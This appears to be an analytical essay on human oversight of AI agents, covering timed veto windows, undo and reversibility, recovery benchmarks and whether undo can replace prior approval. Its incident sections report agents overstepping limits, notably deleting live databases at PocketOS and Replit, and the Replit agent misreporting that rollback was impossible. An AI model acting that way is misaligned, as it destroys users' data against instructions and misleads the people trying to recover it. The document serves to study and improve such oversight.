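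This assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added *WT*, the time a robot spends waiting, to *IT* in the formula. A robot waits because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. If each agent in the example waited four minutes, the limit would fall from 16 to 6.

In one drone simulation, including the time drones spent waiting for the operator reduced the predicted number that one person could supervise by up to 67%. The number still fell by 36% under management by exception, where the drones did more by themselves. Drones waited mostly because people hadn't noticed a problem. This usually just delays a drone, but an agent with a veto window will act if nobody notices its notice, so the number of agents that one person can safely supervise may be lower still.

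### Agents that go ahead without an answer

Some coding agents already use timers. Cognition's Devin studies the user's code and proposes a plan before it starts. According to *Interactive Planning* in Cognition's documentation as of July 2026, the user has 30 seconds by default to comment on the plan before Devin proceeds. Users can change this in the settings or click "Wait for my approval" to make Devin wait for their feedback.

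That button is a good idea because it lets a user with only a vague doubt take more time, instead of having to decide within 30 seconds that the plan is wrong. She still has to be at the screen to press it. Someone who has just given Devin a task may well be watching when the plan appears, in which case the formula's 2.5% would be much too low. That figure would fit better for someone who had moved on to other work.

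Cognition also suggests starting several sessions at the beginning of the day and coming back later to draft pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A programmer who did this for ten tasks would have ten 30-second windows and would probably miss most of them, but she could still review the draft changes before adding them to the project.

It isn't clear how long Cognition intends to keep the countdown. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced that Devin would wait for approval when it was unsure of its plan and otherwise proceed automatically, and that the company would phase out the setting that controlled whether Devin went ahead. The 2026 documentation still describes both the setting and the 30-second wait, so Cognition either changed its plans or left an outdated page online.

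An agent's confidence may indicate whether it will complete a task, but it doesn't show whether the plan could do harm. An agent could be very confident about attaching the wrong spreadsheet. Cognition found that users were twice as likely to accept Devin's finished code when it had reported high confidence as when it had reported low confidence, which suggests that the ratings contain some information about whether Devin will complete the task.

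Google's coding agent, Jules, also shows its plan first. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, users can open each step, ask for changes and click to approve. If they navigate away, Jules automatically approves the plan when a timer runs out, "so there is no need to babysit". Google doesn't state how long the timer runs, so it is hard for users to know how long they can safely step away.

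Jules therefore seems to use explicit approval for people who stay on the page and a timer for people who leave it. This is the reverse of a countdown that starts when the overseer opens the notice. Jules's arrangement gives the agent more freedom when nobody is watching, and a user who closes the page because she dislikes the plan in effect lets it go ahead.

Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews and improves every plan that no person has to approve, before Jules runs any code. Google reports that this reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. A failed task is not the same as a harmful one, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans the second agent stops.

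An unread plan in Jules should usually do limited damage. Each task runs in a fresh virtual machine, a separate simulated computer with its own copy of the user's code, according to Google's *FAQ*. A bad plan may waste an afternoon without affecting anything outside that machine. A timer is therefore easier to justify for Jules than for an agent that emails clients.

Limiting the damage each task can do doesn't reduce the number of plans people have to review. Google's *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner* describes a team that runs a group of Jules agents on a daily schedule, with separate agents for jobs such as fixing security problems and adding tests. Google presents the team's freedom to concentrate on other work as an advantage. The team probably isn't reading each plan as it appears, so any real checking has to happen when the finished code arrives.

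Both companies apply the timer to a whole plan rather than to each action in it, so this kind of window would have closed before the consultant's agent picked the wrong file.

### Experiments with pilots and drone operators

Most experiments on consent and exception predate AI agents by about twenty years and used much simpler automation. They are still useful because they tested whether people recognise a bad proposal in the time they have.

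Olson and Sarter gave 30 airline pilots descents that each contained a conflict. Either the air traffic controller's instruction had conflicting goals, or the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often didn't detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop it. They did worst with conflicts in how the automation carried out an instruction, and missed these most often when the automation did more than they expected.

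The consultant's leak is a mistake of this kind, because the agent sent the project figures she asked for along with something else. If she checks the proposal against her request, she will find the figures and may not look for anything extra. The 50% chance of recognition in the table may therefore be too high, particularly for short windows. The experiment tested only consent, so it can't show whether a veto window would have been better or worse. But a pilot or consultant in a hurry has the same difficulty noticing the mistake whether they have to approve the action or veto it.

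Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the designs more directly by having people supervise up to four simulated aircraft under manual control, consent or exception. Consent gave the best performance and situational awareness, according to Cummings and Mitchell's summary in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. A follow-up in 2004 found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell point out that both experiments applied one level of automation to everything from steering to managing the mission, which makes it hard to tell what helped.

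In their own experiment, they kept the steering and navigation the same and varied only the help with the mission. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy a series of targets. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. For three participants, the drones armed and fired by themselves, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the participant could veto the action. The other nine had to order each drone to arm and fire, and got varying amounts of help with planning.

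During the sessions, participants sometimes received messages that a target should no longer be destroyed. The messages appeared in red in a chat window, with a sound. To use the veto properly, a participant had to read the message, remember it and connect it with a box elsewhere on the display.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives fuller results. Participants wrongly destroyed eight targets in total, seven of them in the busier session. The veto group and the group with the least automated help each made more of these mistakes than the other two groups. None of the differences was statistically significant, and eight mistakes are far too few to rank four groups of three people.

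Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group trusted the automation too much. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the group with the least help also did badly, since those participants themselves gave every order to fire. They may have been too busy to keep up with the messages. The researchers counted all eight mistakes as "errors of commission", or wrong actions, though someone in the veto group could make one by doing nothing, which may feel less like a decision.

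On other measures, the veto group did well. It had the highest overall scores, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busier session, though, its scores were significantly higher than those of only one other group. Its members also answered messages about as slowly as the people with the least help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the veto group had to work harder to keep track of drones they weren't directly controlling. Participants' ratings of their own workload didn't differ significantly between the groups.

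No group in this experiment had to approve each shot, so the experiment doesn't compare a veto window with explicit approval. Cummings and Mitchell treat the group that received scheduling recommendations as the closest to consent. That group did worst in the busier session, mainly because participants kept requesting later deadlines for their targets and neglected the drones in the meantime. This problem came from how the software presented future workload, so the result is weak evidence about approval.

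The most useful finding for veto windows is that drones waited mainly because participants did not realise that a drone needed attention. This accounted for 72% of waiting time in the busier session and 63% in the quieter one, while queues accounted for only 11% and 5%. A queue is easier to manage because the person knows that something is waiting. One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. An overseer with twelve open windows might also do better to check a few properly and pause the rest, if the software allows it.

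### A short time to stop a weapon

Whether people can use a short veto has had more attention in the debate over weapons, where mistakes can do much more harm. In his 2018 guidelines, Sharkey calls a restricted time to veto unacceptable, partly because of how people reason under pressure. Judging whether a target is legitimate takes deliberate thought, which requires attention and memory and is easily disrupted by stress. An operator who has to decide quickly falls back on automatic reasoning, and so tends to accept the computer's suggestion, suppress doubt and ignore information that isn't in view. The operator might, for example, mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy when he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats.

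Sharkey's example of the danger is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the war in Iraq, killing three people. Mitchell and colleagues confirm that the army often ran Patriot in a mode that gives operators a limited time to veto. The incidents show that such a system can kill the wrong people, but they don't show that the same operators would have decided better if they had been asked for approval under the same time pressure. Sharkey also cites an experiment in which operators supervising Tomahawk missiles became less accurate when the computer was wrong, but that experiment involved approval rather than a veto. His case against the veto is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

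Defenders of timed vetoes reply that some threats arrive too fast for prior approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe an officer who coordinates a warship's air defences. If the officer is overloaded and sends orders late, enemy aircraft could damage or sink the ship. A system that waits for approval could lead to the deaths of people it is supposed to protect, while a veto at least gives the officer some chance to prevent a mistake. But Mitchell and colleagues also note that an overloaded officer could fail to call off a weapon aimed at a commercial airliner.

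The argument from speed supports automatic firing better than it supports the veto. An officer who doesn't have time to judge whether to approve a target doesn't have time to judge whether to veto it either. The veto helps mainly when the officer already knows something that the system doesn't, such as that a friendly aircraft is due to pass at that moment. Otherwise it may add little protection, and the officer could still take the blame for not using it.

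Cummings and Mitchell argue that fast, complex operations will need automation to respond in time and keep the workload manageable. But they think management by exception may not be suitable where a wrong action could do serious harm, as when a drone releases a weapon, and would be better suited to lower-risk work such as reconnaissance.

### What carries over to office agents

Sharkey's point about hurried reasoning applies to the consultant, who would also be more likely to trust the agent's description and less likely to wonder what it left out. His conditions for human control include enough time to deliberate and the ability to react to changes since the plan was made. An office agent could help meet the second condition by repeating its notice if someone edits the spreadsheet during the window. His legal objection concerns the protection of civilians, so it doesn't apply to email. The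 consultant's clients might still object to their data staying private only if she checks her phone.

The need for speed justifies a veto window much less often for emails than for missile defence. The officer's deadline depends on when the missile will arrive, but a developer chose the consultant's ten minutes, and few emails would do harm by arriving an hour late. The developer can usually lengthen the window or add a button that holds the email until the consultant has read the attachment. For urgent emails, such as a warning that a client's payment system is failing, the developer could keep the window short and prevent the agent from attaching files, so that the consultant has much less to check.

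## Undo: which agent actions can be reversed

Once a veto window has closed, the consultant can only try to reverse what the agent did. With an undo design, she relies on reversal from the start. Software companies use "undo" to mean at least four different things, so whether an undo button helps her depends on what it does.

The software may restore a saved state, as when a word processor brings back yesterday's version of a document. It may cancel one action with an inverse operation, such as removing a colleague's access to a folder after the agent granted it. It may compensate for an effect that remains, by refunding a payment or sending a correction. Or it may delay the action so that the user has time to cancel it.

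Restoring an old version also erases good changes that people have made since, while an inverse operation can leave those changes in place. Compensation adds a second event without removing the first, so a client's bank statement shows both a charge and a refund. Delaying an action lets people cancel it before there is anything to reverse.

### The "undo send" button

Gmail's "undo send" works by delaying the email. According to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. After someone clicks Send, Gmail displays "Message sent" and an undo button, but it doesn't send the email until the period ends. Ask Leo!'s *How Does "Undo Send" Work?* suggests "delay send" as a better name. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that there is no other way to recall an email once the period ends.

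The button therefore provides a veto window of at most 30 seconds. That may be enough for someone who clicks Send and then notices a missing attachment, but it is rarely enough for someone whose agent sends the email while she is away. A developer who classified sending email as reversible because of this button would give the agent too much freedom.

### How software returns to an earlier state

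The simplest undo method is a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. The software makes the copy before the agent acts and restores it if the user objects. A version history keeps many such copies, or a record of the differences between them, so the user can choose how far back to go.

A transaction log lists each action in order, with its inputs and results. To reverse the work, the software goes through the log backwards. It also needs a way to reverse each entry, so developers can pair tools in advance, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". The software then uses the booking reference from the log to cancel the flight.

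Staging keeps changes away from the original until someone accepts them. An agent might edit a copy of a file or make provisional changes to a database. A "commit" makes those changes permanent, and a "rollback" discards them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it can do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. The consultant's leak fails the last condition. Even a perfect backup of her spreadsheet wouldn't help, because the leak didn't change the spreadsheet.

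### A file, a card and an email

Suppose the consultant asks her agent to bill a client for 12 hours at $100 an hour, and the agent misreads the timesheet as 21 hours. It changes the total in the invoice file to $2,100, charges that amount to the client's card and emails the client a receipt. The table shows what each method could do about the error.

| Method | Invoice file | Card charge | Email |
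|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a saved state | Brings back the old file | Changes only her own records | Changes only her own mailbox |
| Inverse operation | Reverses the edit | Cancels the charge, if the payment company hasn't finished processing it | Not available |
| Compensation | Rarely needed | Refunds the money, usually after some days | Corrects the receipt, which the client may have read |
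| Delay, if she notices in time | Discards the draft edit | Prevents the charge | Prevents the email |

It makes sense to refund the extra $900 first, then fix the invoice and then tell the client what happened. Recovery software usually undoes the latest action first, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. Here, it would correct the email, refund the card and then restore the file. But if the correction promised a refund and the refund then failed, the client would have two wrong emails. The agent also shouldn't restore the file before the refund if the file holds the only record of what it charged, so it's better to keep the log somewhere else.

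The agent could have made the mistake easier to undo by staging its work. It could have edited a copy of the invoice, asked the card company to reserve the money without collecting it, and left the email in the drafts folder. But the charge and the email would then have to wait for the consultant to release them, which is explicit approval, or for a timer to run out, which is a veto window. Staging therefore relies on the designs that undo was supposed to replace.

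### When the confirmation never arrives

Sometimes it is unclear whether there is anything to undo. If the payment company charges the card but the connection drops before the agent gets the confirmation, the log shows an attempted charge but not whether it went through. Trying again could charge the client twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models on 12 workflows, including payments and database changes. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the researchers repeated those successful trials but withheld a confirmation, the agents succeeded in 46.7%. Agents that just tried again duplicated an action, such as a charge, in 53.3% of their trials. Further tests with commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

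The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the receiving service can ignore a repeat. In a test with a subscription renewal, keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100%. But across all 12 workflows, they raised it only from 43% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only three of the services recognised the keys, so an agent's developer can't solve this problem alone. *Agent libOS* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier systems, in which a local log was not enough to guarantee what happened outside the system.

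### Why reversal fails

Disclosure is the clearest obstacle to undo. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Deleting it may still be worthwhile because it stops more people from reading it, but it can't reverse the disclosure to those who already have.

People may also have acted on the result. If the $2,100 charge pushed the client's account into overdraft, a $900 refund wouldn't cover the bank's fee. If the client cancelled another purchase because of the charge, the agent's log wouldn't show it. The developer can pair "charge card" with "refund card" in advance but can't define a reversal for everything a client might do between the two.

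Later work can also depend on the agent's change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a text file, adding an edit by someone else and then reversing the agent's edit. In all four test files, restoring the whole snapshot erased the other person's work. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

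They found the same problem in Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code. If a colleague had saved a new version after the agent did, the usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. A simple check that the agent's version was still the latest prevented this. The file experiments involved one change at a time, and recovery is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may then require coordination with the others.

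Finally, the agent may be able to destroy the backup. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and one command deleted both. The company still had a usable backup from three months earlier. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A backup that the agent had no permission to delete would have prevented most of that work.

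### Partly reversible actions

PocketOS got some of its data back, at considerable cost, so neither "reversible" nor "irreversible" describes the deletion well. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes instead: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They classified 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which change something.

| Class | Tools | Share of the tools that change something |
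|---|---|---|
| Restorable | 31 | 15% |
| Compensable | 18 | 9% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 19% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 57% |

The researchers produced these draft labels with AI assistance, and the labels don't show how often agents use each tool. One of the researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft, while 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. The exact shares are therefore doubtful, but the review gives no reason to think the draft made tools look less reversible than they are.

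A tool's name, such as "close tab", may not be enough to tell whether its action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text in a simple text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

*POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1. Actions that irreversibly affect the outside world get 0. If an action can only be compensated for, its score is reduced by a fraction representing what the compensation doesn't restore. For example, if an exact inverse would score 1 and the unrecovered loss is 0.2, a payment that can only be refunded scores 0.8. The score lets software compare actions, but it may not reflect who bears the loss. Waiting three days for a refund may be trivial for a large company but serious for a client whose rent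 was due.

Reversibility also changes with time. Suppose the agent shares the confidential spreadsheet through a link, and the client checks email at random moments, once every half-hour on average, and opens every link immediately. The chance that the client hasn't opened the file is about 85% after five minutes and 14% after an hour. Withdrawing the link is just as easy after an hour, but much less likely to prevent the disclosure. To have a good chance of preventing it, the consultant would have to discover the mistake quickly, which people may or may not do.

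### GoEX and later recovery systems

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal for letting agents act before a person reviews the action. It argues that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge the action in advance, especially when the action is code. The accompanying software lets users undo an action where possible and otherwise tries to limit the damage.

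For actions on web services, such as sending a Slack message, GoEX looks up an inverse action in a table. If the table has none, GoEX prompts a language model to write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say their approach is to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". Even one mistake could be too many for an important action, so developers can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions with a known inverse.

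For databases, GoEX gives the user two options. A language model can write an inverse operation, which GoEX tries out on a small test database, or GoEX can hold the transaction open until the user accepts the result. Holding the transaction open guarantees that the user can reject the changes, but other people may have to wait for the database. For files, GoEX uses Git, which protects only the folder the user has chosen.

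Patil and colleagues' main example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, which is almost exactly the consultant's problem. They accept that nobody can unsend an email after some time has passed, so they propose limiting the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read emails but not send them. This would have prevented the leak, but the consultant would have had to send the figures herself. The paper describes how GoEX works but reports no recovery rates.

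Later systems have been tested more thoroughly, though on narrower jobs. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system and scores the severity of the fault. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is worse afterwards, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, a bad update raised the score from 15 to 30, and reversing it brought the score back to 15.

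STRATUS refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. In two sets of tests, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents. That figure counts repairs by the whole system, not successful reversals. STRATUS also lets only one agent change the system at a time. This avoids the problem of later work depending on an action that needs to be undone, but it would be hard to arrange in an office.

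*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used a log and compensating actions for more ordinary tasks. In its hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs. *SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system that also uses compensating actions, succeeded in one, and agents without a recovery system succeeded in none. With GPT-5.4, a more advanced model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that agents can fail to cancel two bookings even with a recovery system.

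RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool. This is a dangerous assumption for an agent that sends emails, because a tool may have no compensating action when its damage is permanent. STRATUS's rule of refusing such actions is safer, but it would stop an agent from doing many useful jobs.

Agents do even worse when they have to work out for themselves how to return to an earlier state. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They moved each agent off course and checked whether it restored an earlier state. They also repeated the remaining steps of the task and checked whether the result was the same, to catch changes that a screenshot would miss.

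When agents carried on with the task, the best open-source agent restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. Asking agents to go back raised the success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points, but even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 often failed. A failed attempt can also leave things worse. Adding a recovery step to full tasks lowered one agent's success rate from 54.9% to 51.6%, though the test had only two runs and the drop could be chance.

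Newer models may recover better, but few researchers have worked on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### The Replit database

An agent may also be wrong when a user asks it what can be undone. In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything.

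The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, according to Fortune (2025). In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the agent had called recovery impossible because "it had destroyed all database versions". He tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the available recovery options.

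After the recovery, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still repeated the agent's false claim that there was no way to roll back the changes, although it also quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data that he could have restored.

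It wasn't obvious what the rollback covered, either. According to a description quoted by The Stack, it included database changes but affected the user's "development environment", where programmers try things out. Lemkin's data was in the live database. Masad later announced that Replit would automatically separate the two and improve its rollback system. The lack of separation let the agent delete live data, and it may also be why the rollback could restore that data.

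Lemkin recovered more than the agent had told him he could, while PocketOS lost its backups along with its data. A company that plans to rely on undo should therefore test it before giving an agent access. It could delete a copy of its database using the agent's permissions, then measure how long the restoration takes and how much data is missing.

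## Whether undo can replace prior approval

A company whose backups work might be tempted to stop its agents from asking permission at all. Approval requests interrupt people, who often click "allow" by reflex, while an undo button bothers nobody until something goes wrong. But undo can fully replace prior approval only if four things are true:

1. Reversal removes all of the harm.
2. Somebody notices the mistake in time.
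3. That person chooses to reverse it.
4. Skipping the request costs nothing else of value.

All four tests are plausibly met when an agent edits the consultant's own draft of a proposal, if the software keeps every version and she reads the draft before using it. Asking her to approve each edit would mostly waste her time. The email with the confidential sheet fails the first test because she can't take back what the client has read.

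Undo doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using, since approval isn't perfect either. If every mistake does the same amount of harm, the share of the harm that undo removes is:

*P*(notices in time) × *P*(reverses it, if she notices) × share of the harm that reversal removes

Suppose she notices 60% of mistakes in time and reverses 90% of those, and each reversal removes 80% of the harm. Undo then removes about 43% of the total harm. These numbers are invented, but 43% falls between the catch rates for manual approval in Anthropic's trial (13.6%) and Yan's experiment (59.6%). Undo could plausibly reduce harm more than careless approval does, but less than careful approval does.

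### Finding out in time

When an action affects other people, the overseer is often in a race to discover the mistake before they act on it. Suppose the agent shares the confidential file through a link. The client opens new links once every 30 minutes on average, and the consultant checks the agent's work once every *D* minutes on average, both at random moments. In any short slice of time, her chance of checking is proportional to 1/*D* and the client's chance of opening the link is proportional to 1/30. The chance that she gets there first is therefore:

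(1/*D*) / (1/*D* + 1/30) = 30/(30 + *D*)

She wins the race 60% of the time if she checks every 20 minutes, but only 11% of the time if she checks every four hours.

She also has to recognise the problem. If she does so half the time, checking every 20 minutes prevents 30% of the leaks. Explicit approval would prevent 50%, because the agent doesn't share the file until she has looked. Undo would match that only if she recognised the problem 83% of the time after the agent had acted. Patil and colleagues may be right that results are easier to judge than proposals when the agent makes a chart or a web page, but a spreadsheet with a second sheet looks the same before and after the agent shares it.

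Many programmers already rely on checking an agent's work afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 74% of 115 software practitioners said they manually reviewed the agent's changes, and 67% checked its logs or reasoning. But 42% of those who answered the later questions sometimes stopped reading the reasoning early or skipped it because they were tired or busy, or because there was too much of it. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some code, read none of it and shipped it once it passed a test.

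A test like that would miss damage elsewhere. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project and found that it had changed others too. About 63% of those surveyed had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed, and 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. A complete log would help someone trace what happened, but only if she knew to open it. Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to find rather than just showing more.

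People can even overlook a result that contradicts their own decision. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes used a card trick to swap the faces. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and often endorsed the face they had rejected. Neither face was a wrong answer, so a consultant should be more likely to notice a bill that lists 21 hours instead of 12. She might not be more likely to notice that the agent had booked the wrong one of two similar hotels.

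### Choosing to reverse it

Someone who notices an agent's mistake may still not undo it. The result stays in place unless she acts, and reversing it can cause problems that refusing the request wouldn't have caused. If she withdraws a link the agent shared with a client, the client may ask why. If she restores yesterday's version of a spreadsheet, she may erase a colleague's work.

Suppose the agent offers a client a 20% discount that the consultant would never have approved. By the time she finds out, the client has thanked her for it. She may reasonably decide that withdrawing the discount would do more damage than honouring it. She can still undo the offer, but she can no longer refuse the discount before the client hears of it, as prior approval would have allowed.

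Research on reversible decisions gives some idea of how people behave when they can change their minds, though it concerns choices they made themselves. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert taught Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints, kept one and gave up the other. Some had a few days to swap them, while others had to make a final choice. Only one student asked to swap. In the doctoral thesis *Having second thoughts* (2013), Bullens also notes that people often stick with their first choice.

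This is weak evidence of inertia, because most of the students had presumably kept the print they preferred. The agent chose the attachment for the consultant, so she has less reason than the students to stick with it. Science Norway reports that people who change their minds may feel regret even when the outcome is good, partly because they dwell on what they gave up. But the consultant would be giving up the agent's choice rather than her own.

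Gilbert and Ebert's main finding is more encouraging for undo. They measured how strongly 25 of the students preferred the print they kept, both before the choice and a few days after it. Students whose choice was final grew fonder of their print relative to those who could still swap. The difference persisted after the chance to swap had passed, but was then only marginally significant.

The students with a final choice might have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, Gilbert and Ebert therefore waited until people had chosen before telling them whether they could change their minds. Participants ranked nine art posters and took home either their third or fourth favourite. Among the 29 who ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, those with a final choice moved their poster up about 0.7 places on average, while those who had a month to exchange it barely moved theirs. Participants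 who were asked to predict their feelings didn't expect this difference. When Gilbert and Ebert described both versions to 89 other people, 66.3% said they would rather be in the one that let them change their minds.

Gilbert and Ebert think people look for the good points of something they are stuck with but keep looking for faults if they can still change it. Bullens and colleagues studied this process in three experiments for *Reversible decisions* (2013). According to Leiden Psychology Blog's *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy?*, being able to reverse a choice made people focus on aspects of the options that lowered their satisfaction.

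Looking for faults may be unpleasant for someone who just wants to enjoy a poster, but it is an overseer's job. A consultant might examine a file critically while she can still withdraw it, but persuade herself that the client won't mind its faults once she can't. However, reversible decisions also seem to take up attention. In *Keeping one's options open*, Bullens and colleagues found that ideas related to a decision stayed more active in people's minds while they could still change it. Reversible decisions also reduced people's working memory capacity and increased their regret. If this happened with agents' actions too, a consultant who could still undo forty of them might find it harder to concentrate on any one.

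The original samples were small, and the main results only just reached statistical significance. Later work generally supports them. Bullens and van Harreveld's review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), calls the evidence for lower satisfaction and more regret unequivocal, though Bullens had produced some of that evidence. There doesn't seem to be a large direct replication.

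The effect may also depend on the person. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* reports that in Shiner's study, which used a similar choice of posters, people who search hard for the best option were more satisfied with reversible choices, unlike people who settle for something good enough. *Does choice change preferences?* tested the related idea that merely choosing something makes people like it more, and found no sign of this in a large, preregistered experiment with money lotteries.

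### Twenty students and an email to a professor

The fourth premise is that nobody loses anything of value when the agent doesn't ask. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send messages, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Each student completed five tasks and rated several aspects of each from 1 to 5.

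| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students said the missing confirmation was the riskiest part of the task, and 18 wanted a preview. One had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it, because they might have wanted to add or remove something. An approval request lets the user make such changes before the email is sent, whereas by the time the user clicks undo, the professor may already have read it.

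Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which a user feels when an agent does a task competently but takes a step the user wouldn't have authorised. The idea is plausible, but none of the ratings measured regret, so the researchers inferred it from the students' comments. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so disappointment with the email itself may explain some of the lost trust.

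Pochampally and colleagues also suggest that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. The assignment task had the highest stakes but the lowest demand for approval. In that task, however, OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student still controlled what to submit. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

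The schedule task is more relevant to undo. OpenClaw saved a file in the students' folder without telling them, which surprised eight of the 20. They could easily have deleted the file, but some still found it unsettling. Yet the average wish for approval in this task was only 2.55. Telling people what the agent has done may therefore be enough for small, reversible changes. This inference is tentative because the students rated the whole task rather than the unexpected file.

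All 20 students came from one university and did the tasks in the same order. None of them tried a version of the agent with a preview, a veto window or an undo button. The study is therefore good evidence that these students disliked having an agent send an unreviewed email, but it can't show which design they would have preferred or which would have caught more mistakes. Pochampally and colleagues argue that confirmation beforehand works better than supervision afterwards, citing Virk and Liu's finding that people often miss flaws in AI-generated analyses even after a warning. But someone who misses a flaw in a finished result could just as easily miss it in a preview.

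Experienced users seem more willing to approve an action if it's reversible, but they still want to be asked first. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed used backups and Git to recover from mistakes, but still questioned deletion requests and preferred to delete things personally. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they were less likely to allow deletion than other actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests state whether and how the user can reverse the action. This recommendation rests mostly on the interviews, so we don't know how many practitioners would be less cautious if requests included this information.

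### Acting without permission

There is also a moral objection to acting first and relying on undo. Suppose a neighbour lets himself into your house while you are out, reads for an hour and leaves everything as it was. Most people would say he wronged you, even though you lost nothing and may never find out, because it was up to you who came in. If permission matters in this way, an agent that acts without it can't make up for that by undoing the action.

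Someone who judges actions by their consequences could reply that the neighbour's visit was wrong only because it risked damage or distress. On that view, a reliable undo button removes most of the objection. But the visit still seems wrong even if the neighbour was extremely careful and nobody ever knew. A defender of the view could say that we need a firm rule against entering other people's houses, and that our intuitions follow the rule even in the rare case where breaking it does no harm.

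An agent differs from the neighbour if its user has agreed to let it act first. A consultant who knowingly turns on an undo mode has given the agent permission in advance, so it doesn't wrong her by making an edit she later reverses. The objection applies more clearly when the agent goes beyond what she agreed to, or when her employer chose the mode without asking her.

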